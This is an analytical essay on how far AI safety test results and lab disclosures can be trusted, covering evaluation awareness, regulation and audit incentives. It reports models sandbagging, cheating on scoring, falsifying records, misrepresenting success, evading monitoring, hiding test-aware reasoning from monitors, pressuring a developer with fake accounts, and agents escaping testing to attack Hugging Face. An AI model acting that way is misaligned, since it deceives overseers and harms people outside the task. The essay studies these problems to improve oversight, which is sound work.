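Even if a model often recognises tests, a clean result is no weaker if the model would have acted the same way without recognising them. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the model suspects a test in 960 of them, and it never misbehaves. If suspicion makes no difference, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such situations. If suspicion prevents all misbehaviour, only the other 40 tests provide evidence of how the model behaves without suspicion,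 and its rate of misbehaviour then could be as high as 7 per cent at the same confidence level.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) is the best direct comparison of tests and real use. It studied six models on long tasks in which the model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. The tests already made the models look less safe than they were in real use, so a reader who lowered the results further to allow for evaluation awareness would have made that error larger.

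Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what models think a test is for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not change its results significantly, but telling it the right objective or a wrong one shifted them substantially, in opposite directions. The OpenAI study of metagaming describes how a model could make this mistake by recognising an alignment test but concluding that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, when the test is about refusing dangerous ones.

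This may also explain why Claude Fable 5.2 cheated so much less when peralice told it that its environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", a phrase that hints at the objective. More worryingly, the same post reports that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments of a test set with planted opportunities to cheat, but exploited unintended flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. One task proves little, but we would expect this pattern from a model that has learned to recognise planted opportunities.

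Even well-placed evaluators can disagree about what a clean result means. In 2026 Britain's AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or awareness of the test.

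UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from labs, government, charities and universities. The experts disagreed about whether honeypots, a class of tests that stage temptations for a model, provide meaningful evidence. Labs use these tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Doing badly on purpose

In the 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, models sandbagged on questions about dangerous abilities because researchers had told them to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to sandbag spontaneously.

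OpenAI has since described an intermediate case, a staged test in which the model learns that a high score will keep it from being deployed but is not told to score low. The released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent before the later stages of training. The model's reasoning about evaluation also increased during training, but not in a variant where a low score would keep it from being deployed. The model seems to think about the test most when it could gain from doing badly.

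Awareness of being tested can also stop a model from sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 planned to answer biology questions incorrectly to stay below a limit, then decided that the exercise was probably a test of ethics and submitted the correct answers. In more recent results cited in *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026), models perform worse when a test appears to be about safety and better when it appears to be about ability. A high score on a dangerous task still proves that the model can do it, but a low score doesn't rule out that ability.

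### Making tests more like real use

Evaluators can try to remove the clues that a model is being tested. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary of OpenAI's December account. Better AI will help evaluators build convincing scenarios, but it will also help models recognize them as tests. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether evaluators or models will gain more.

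OpenAI has also tried building tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which it published in June 2026, takes people's conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. The user's messages are real, so they contain fewer signs of a test. The method should work less well for long tasks in which a model edits files or visits websites, because the evaluator has to simulate the results of those actions.

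Others would rather change what models know. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and monitoring methods from training data, but says the case for this so far rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument. Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test. This addresses the last row of the game's table, because a model that misbehaves only when sure it is in real use would seldom be sure enough to do so.

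Measuring behaviour in real use avoids the problem of models recognising tests, though a model may still suspect that someone is monitoring it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with AI programming tools. In about 2 per cent of them a model seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2 per cent a model seriously evaded monitoring. These figures exclude anything the researchers failed to notice, and researchers can collect them only after people have started using the model. They are most useful for checking how well earlier tests predicted behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use for this purpose.

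### Altering a model's internal signs of awareness

Researchers can also suppress the internal activity that accompanies a model's recognition that it is being tested, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its system card, as quoted by a commenter in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one pattern of activity that separates tests from conversations made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Its misbehaviour rate rose above the ordinary rates of the earlier models Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's.

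Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects than suppressing one linked to awareness, which is good evidence that awareness had improved the model's results. The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much to correct those results, which a count of how often the model recognised tests can't do. But Anthropic tried several patterns linked to awareness and only one had much effect, so others it did not identify may matter too. Outside evaluators can't repeat the experiment unless the lab lets them alter the model's internal workings.

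### Training a model to stop mentioning tests

If a lab trained a model until it no longer mentioned tests, the result would be hard to interpret, as OpenAI's metagaming study shows. In one staged test, a model recording measurements is under pressure to falsify those that exceed a permitted limit. Before the later stages of o3's training, 54.9 per cent of samples contained metagaming and the model misbehaved in 95.2 per cent. In the released version, the rates were 2.7 and 0.7 per cent.

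The researchers say they can't yet tell whether both drops mean that the model learned to keep honest records for the right reasons or that it still considers who is checking but has stopped writing this down. Other tests in the study make it harder to believe that the later training removed the habit in general. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent, and on the sandbagging test it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

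Penalising such reasoning directly could make things worse, because a model may learn to avoid detection rather than stop. Even without a penalty, the wording can change. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be monitoring or grading it, which the researchers noticed only after extensive reading by hand. A search for the word "test" would have missed many of these cases.

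If the habit has gone, the model should keep honest records both when researchers suppress its internal signs of awareness of being tested and in real work where it has no reason to expect a check. If the habit is only hidden, misbehaviour should return in at least one of these settings. OpenAI is using models that still write such thoughts down to test whether its methods can detect them, because this will become much harder once models stop writing them down.

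## Weighing what a lab says in its own safety report

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in use, most people learn how safe it is from a report by the company that sells it. Suppose a report concludes that a model can't give a novice much help with making a biological weapon. The lab had to decide which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out the dangerous ability, what result would count as dangerous, which results to publish and how to word the conclusion. It could have made any of these decisions in its own favor without writing anything false.

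### Where a lab can bend the conclusion

Readers can't tell from a test's name what it measures. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that the same label is often used for different measures. On one benchmark, the "safety score" depends on never leaking forbidden information, while on another it is a weighted measure of medical safety. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that results on safety benchmarks closely track general ability. A lab can pick a benchmark on which any stronger model does better and present a gain in general ability as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

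The format of a test matters too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three safety reports from spring 2025. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, with one correct answer per question. The test's makers recommend a harder format, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer. When they later ran both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Their recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't avoiding a known standard, but readers of the report would have concluded that the ability had not grown. A reader can check whether a lab used the standard format and gave the same test to its previous model.

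A lab can make a dangerous ability look weaker by making little effort to draw it out. It may give the model one attempt and no software tools, although a determined criminal would try repeatedly and use any tools available. A model that solves a task in 20 per cent of attempts has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that labs do underestimate their models in this way, and that outsiders can't tell by how much. A related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed to have shown that the model couldn't do software tasks of two to eight hours, but on at least one test Anthropic seems to have got much less out of it than it could have. Readers should check how many attempts the model had, which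 tools it could use and whether the lab switched off its safeguards for the test. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully explained how the lab had drawn out the model's abilities.

Labs set their own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous result. Their safety frameworks state these thresholds and what the lab will do if a model crosses one. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this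 model could not, but it has no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement.

OpenAI set out its reading of the disputed wording in the safety report it published with the model. Whichever reading is right, a threshold is more credible if the lab settled its meaning before seeing the results. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

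A lab can also leave out a comparison that would alarm people. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

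OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The post about AI Lab Watch's review objects that o3 did well on one of the four tests behind this statement and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI did not say what results would have changed its mind. Unless a report names a result that would have led to the opposite verdict, readers can't derive the verdict from the tests and have to take the lab's word for it. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues reviewed named such a result in concrete terms.

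Labs sometimes mislead without meaning to. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that it is hard to know how well a model performs. Google's announcement of an earlier model, PaLM, made the model look better than it was for most uses, partly because a common prompting technique that helps other models often made PaLM worse.

### What labs publish and leave out

A large study of what labs choose to show covers ability rather than safety. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 companies mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. They counted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2 per cent were each used by only one company and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release. The most popular, a maths contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.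 Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that mentioned it presented it as a coding test.

Readers can therefore rarely compare two models on the results their makers highlight. This doesn't prove that companies pick flattering tests, because more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so companies releasing models early that year could not have used them, and a specialised model may need specialised tests. Baack and colleagues also left out safety reports because they wanted to know how companies advertise.

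Reviews of technical and safety disclosures also find gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. The researchers had changed their criteria and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. The index also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge contamination.

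Reed and colleagues checked labs' safety reports against a list of 23 points that outside experts need to know about a chemical or biological test. At least one report fully covered each of eight points, and at least one partly covered each of another eight, but no report covered the remaining seven. Reed and colleagues had chosen these reports for their detail, so others at the time probably disclosed less. None of the reports they checked gave a sample question. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning.

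Labs also revise the commitments by which readers judge their reports. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of labs' safety frameworks with the labs' own accounts of the changes. In eight revisions that came with such an account, Zhu counted 392 material changes. The labs' accounts did not mention 30 per cent of them and named only the general area of another 34 per cent. Across all twelve revisions in the study, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Labs failed to identify 70 per cent of these changes properly, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

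Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous speed-up. It later replaced this example with a comparison to "historical rates", which is harder to check, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Language models did most of the coding for Zhu's study, and they often disagreed about whether a lab had described a change fully or only vaguely. They agreed much better on whether the lab had mentioned the change at all, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable. The pattern doesn't prove that labs hide bad news, because, as Zhu notes, the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Readers can avoid the problem by comparing the old and new texts themselves. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing marked-up copies of most of its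 revisions, but not of its largest one.

Critics of labs can be selective too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating either labs' safety reports or academic papers on attacks as an unbiased measure of how models behave.

### When to believe an interested party

How much readers can learn from a lab that wants to look safe depends on the penalty it would face for a false statement. If there is no penalty, readers can get only very rough information from the lab, as Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose a model's safety lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The lab knows the value but wants readers to believe it is ten points higher. Readers can't trust exact figures, because if they did, a lab whose model is at 50 would claim 60.

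The lab can credibly tell readers only whether its model's safety is above or below 30. Readers then assume the average of the range they are given, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". A lab at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, and both estimates miss that by 25 points, so it has no preference between them. Labs with safer models prefer the higher estimate and labs with less safe ones prefer the lower, so no lab has a reason to lie.

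This rough statement removes 63 per cent of the reader's uncertainty. If the lab wants to seem 20 points safer than it is, the dividing line drops to 10 and the statement removes only 27 per cent. At 25 points or more, readers learn nothing from what the lab says. They also learn nothing from a statement such as a general assurance that the lab takes safety seriously, if the lab wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth. A company launching a product is probably closer to this position.

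Readers can learn much more from facts they can verify, since a lab can withhold such facts but can't alter them. Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that under these conditions all the facts should become known. Suppose five labs have verifiable safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If they all stay silent, readers assume each has the average score of 50, so the labs with 90 and 70 publish. The three silent labs now average 30, so the lab with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the lab with 30 also publishes, and readers correctly conclude that the remaining lab scored 10.

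This reasoning fails if silence can have an innocent explanation, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are ten labs, and only five of them ran the test, with the same scores as before. The other five labs' models are equally safe on average, and readers don't know which labs ran the test. The labs that scored 30 and 10 now do better by staying silent, because readers judge each of the seven silent labs by their average, 41. Readers also underrate the labs that have no result, putting them at 41 instead of 50.

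Readers of safety reports seldom have a full list of the tests a lab ran. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers register their plans before running a test and keep the results that show no effect. Readers would then know which results to expect, and a missing one would count against the lab.

Many safety claims can be proven false, and a lab that exaggerates them risks a fine or a loss of trust. Kartik (2009) found that people in this position inflate their claims, but that a reader who knows the penalties they face can still work out the truth over much of the range. As in signal jamming with scores, readers can subtract the usual exaggeration, except near the top of the scale, where labs with different levels of safety all make the strongest claim available. Readers can therefore learn less from "no meaningful risk" than from a claim with specific limits.

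A lab can expect to profit from a false claim if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that playing down a danger lets a lab launch a month earlier, that the extra month is worth $50 million, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of someone proving the claim false. The penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter the lab. If exposure would also cost the lab $150 million in lost customers, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough. A smaller fine can therefore deter a lab that depends on its customers' trust.

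### Admissions that also advertise

People tend to believe an admission that harms the speaker, because few would invent one. But a lab that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also saying the model is very capable. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic may have published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public.

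Suppose that 30 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that labs announce the danger in 80 per cent of those cases. If a warning only hurts sales, labs will rarely issue one for a harmless model, say 5 per cent of the time. A model with a warning then has an 87 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 30 per cent for new models overall. If warnings also attract investors, and labs issue them for half of all harmless models, a model with a warning has only a 41 per cent chance of being dangerous.

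A lab's warning about its own model is more credible when issuing it harms the lab's interests. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, it advertised how capable the model was but also exposed itself to a dispute about the safeguards it was obliged to provide. Delaying a launch or restricting who can use a model is better evidence of danger than a warning alone because the lab gives up revenue, though a lab that isn't ready to launch loses little by delaying.

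A lab's admissions of weak tests or failed safeguards are easier to believe than its favourable claims, because they do little to promote the lab or its model. For example, Anthropic weakened its own earlier claim about how well aligned Claude Opus 5 was when it reported that awareness of being tested had shaped some of the model's choices. But admitting one fault doesn't show that a lab has disclosed the rest. The lab may expect the fault to come out anyway, or hope that admitting it will make its other claims more convincing.

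### What a false claim costs now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalises false safety claims. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A company that develops the most advanced models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new model that the law covers, it must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders took part. It may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

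The law exempts statements a lab made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the ban doesn't cover false claims about smaller dangers. It applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, which leaves out capable models trained with less computation. Labs may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

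The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature lists the ways lawmakers softened the bill, including cutting this maximum from $10 million and adding a good-faith exemption.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include giving the European Commission misleading information in reply to a formal request. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. As Zhu describes, labs that sign it must review their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with an account of how and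 why the framework changed. A lab can meet this duty with a vague description, and Zhu would rather require labs to list every material change.

The table shows how much a lab could gain from a false claim before the gain outweighed each maximum fine, leaving aside any loss of trust. The European row assumes a lab with annual sales of $20 billion.

| Maximum fine | 5% chance of paying | 20% chance | 50% chance |
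|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | $500,000 | $2 million | $5 million |
| $600 million (EU AI Act) | $30 million | $120 million | $300 million |

For a large lab, a single fine under SB 53 is trivial next to the value of an earlier launch. The law matters more if a court counts many violations, or if a finding against the lab drives away its customers.

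US authorities are also using general consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed its subpoenas in October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that they run to about 50 pages for each company and ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Investigators could use these documents to compare what a lab told the public with what it knew.

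By late October the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. If Anthropic is right, the investigation may do little to discourage false claims, because a penalty deters lying only if honest labs are less likely to face it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident that July, in which about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and by OpenAI's own account,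 it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state still has to prove these allegations.

The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect customer data or its services.

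California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair-competition law. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as the violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would deter false claims better than a fixed sum because the amount owed would rise with the profits.

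### Employees and incident reports

How well a penalty deters false claims depends on the chance of catching them, and the people most likely to know about one work at the lab. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for reports and tell them what came of their reports. Lawmakers dropped contractors from the protection.

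Suppose that 20 people know a claim is false and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. The fine needed to outweigh a gain of $50 million is about $78 million at that chance of exposure, compared with $250 million at a 20 per cent chance. If ten of the 20 are contractors who keep quiet because they lack protection, the chance drops to 40 per cent and the fine needed rises to $125 million. Colleagues influence each other, though, so one report may encourage others, and a climate of fear may silence everyone.

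Incident reports let someone check a lab's claims against what happened later. Under SB 53 a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Most of the cases it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have to qualify as this kind of case, and a lab could dispute nearly every one of these conditions.

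*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may face pressure to omit a near miss from a public summary because it did no harm. But near misses are far more common than disasters, so they show much sooner whether a lab's safeguards work as it claims. Readers would also need to know how many tests the lab ran. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand tests but might be consistent with careful work in ten million.

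The public will see little of this information. The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Labs also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and these summaries are confidential too. Customers therefore can't use these records to check a particular lab's claims, as officials can. The yearly summary may still help readers judge how far to trust labs in general.

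### Whether liability makes labs test or say less

A lab can avoid making a false statement by saying nothing. One contributor to the online discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, especially if their views differ from prevailing opinion. An engineer who believes the danger is greater than most people think might then avoid the subject in an interview.

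Readers would lose more if labs withheld warnings or detailed results than if they dropped vague reassurances, which contain almost no information. The good-faith exemption is meant to prevent such withholding by protecting labs that report their findings carefully but turn out to be wrong.

The exemption may also protect a lab that chose not to test for dangers. Suppose a test has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a danger, and dealing with it would delay a launch and cost the lab $100 million. Running the test then costs the lab $30 million on average, plus the price of the test itself. If the lab skips the test, it can sincerely say it knows of no danger. A court might find that belief unreasonable, but only if it could establish what a careful lab would have tested.

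SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish the results of the assessments in their frameworks. But each lab writes its own framework and can promise fewer tests next time. Zhu has too little data to show whether the law has led labs to do so. Labs failed to properly identify 60 per cent of material changes in three revisions before 2026 and 67 per cent in five later ones. Of all changes, 78 per cent weakened a commitment before 2026 and 72 per cent did afterwards.

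A regulator could make omissions from safety reports visible by naming a minimum set of tests and requiring labs to give a result or an explanation for each. Readers could then no longer mistake a hidden bad result on one of those tests for a test that nobody had thought to run. A lab could still prepare its model for the listed tests, or make little effort to draw out dangerous abilities, so the regulator would also need someone to check how the lab ran them.

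## Judging an audit by who pays and who checks the auditor

An auditor can see failed runs, training data and tests that a lab chose not to publish, which readers can't. In the worked example where labs gamed by different amounts, a score removed only 61 per cent of the reader's uncertainty. Suppose an auditor finds half of the inflation in a lab's score and tells readers, who subtract it. Each point of gaming now gains the lab only half as much, so labs game less, and the auditor still tells readers about half of the inflation that remains. The score then removes 78 per cent of their uncertainty, close to the 80 per cent it would remove if nobody gamed.

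Even a moderately thorough audit is therefore worth a lot if the auditor is honest. But the lab often chooses and pays the auditor, controls what the auditor sees, and can stop unwelcome findings from being published. The lab can then game the audit as well as the test, and readers who expect this will discount honest audits too.

### Shopping for a favourable opinion

Companies that sell bonds pay rating agencies to judge how likely the companies are to repay. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because a company can ask several agencies and publish only the best rating.

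Suppose three honest auditors rate a model whose true safety score is 70, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the three ratings will average about 74. If the standard deviation is only 1, the highest rating will average less than 71. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that sellers gain most from shopping for the highest rating when their products are complicated, because honest raters disagree most about those products. The safety of a new AI model is very hard to rate, so a lab could gain a lot by shopping among auditors.

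Investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model don't realise that companies shop for ratings. A reader who realises that an AI lab might shop for auditors in the same way would still need to know how many auditors the lab had asked, just as they would need to know how many test runs it had left unpublished.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) modeled rating agencies that may inflate their clients' ratings. In the model, an agency earns its fee only if the client buys the rating, and its main reason not to inflate is the damage to its reputation if the bond later fails. Agencies inflate ratings more in booms and when many investors are trusting. Competition can increase inflation, because a client that gets a poor rating from one agency can go to another.

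Real ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This gives an agency less reason to inflate a rating, but a client can still hide a bad one unless someone publishes every rating it requests.

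### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when the terms they work under change. Since 1996 many of Gujarat's high-polluting plants have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred an auditing firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

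The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers changed the audit rules for a random half of them. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

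Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants on the old terms. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings met the standard, compared with 56 per cent of the colleges'.

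The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 in every 100 readings to between five and six. If auditors never failed a clean plant, a reading of "compliant" was true about two times in three under the old terms and about nine times in ten under the new ones. The old rate was only slightly better than the 56 per cent the regulator could have assumed without an audit.

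About six months after the last audits, plants on the new terms were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the standard barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest audit. The size of the effect is less certain because a few extremely dirty plants on the old terms inflate it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

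The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. But some audit firms worked on the old and new terms at once, and the same firm reported more honestly on the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from attracting better auditors, and it's unlikely that auditors became honest simply because they were richer. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. That evidence is weaker because the bonus began for all the auditors on the new terms at once, so something else could have changed at the same time.

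Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. With a flat fee alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor. Repeat checks would have less effect if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. An AI audit reform that copied only one of these changes might therefore disappoint.

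### Official car fuel figures in Europe

European carmakers also had a say in who tested them. They paid for the laboratory tests behind a new car's official fuel consumption figure, and could seek approval in any EU country. They could prepare the test car, for instance by fitting tyres with low rolling resistance. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that in 2001 new cars used about 9 per cent more fuel on the road than in the official test. By 2015 they used about 42 per cent more.

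In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021) used data on Dutch drivers' fuel purchases and found that gaming rose sharply as Europe introduced limits on carbon emissions, which regulators measured in the same test. The limits made the test matter more to carmakers, as in the examples where higher stakes led labs to game more.

Many drivers knew that official figures understated fuel use, but those who judged the gap by an older car underestimated it for a new one. Suppose someone found that their 2001 car used 9 per cent more fuel than advertised, and in 2015 bought a car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 kilometres. They would expect it to use 5.45 litres, but it would actually use 7.1. Over 15,000 kilometres a year, that is about 250 litres more than expected.

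It is less clear how far buyers in general allowed for the gap. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained from gaming on balance even if they believed the figures, because carmakers spent less on real improvements and passed on much of the saving in lower prices. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. An AI lab's customers could similarly gain from a gamed safety audit if it brought them a cheaper or earlier product, while other people bore much of the risk.

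The European Union introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and has since required new cars to record the fuel they use, which makes it possible to check the test against ordinary driving. According to the European Commission, petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, so no single correction would be right for both kinds of car.

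### Who chooses and pays for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for auditing the leading labs' safety and security practices. The lead author heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The plan has four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if a lab tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use these levels to tell a brief outside test from a thorough investigation.

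In September 2026 the leaders of several labs promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Six companies also signed a White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old terms.

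Some AI auditors nevertheless depend less on their clients' money than Gujarat's auditors did. METR, a nonprofit that has assessed models from most of the leading labs, relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free computing from the labs.

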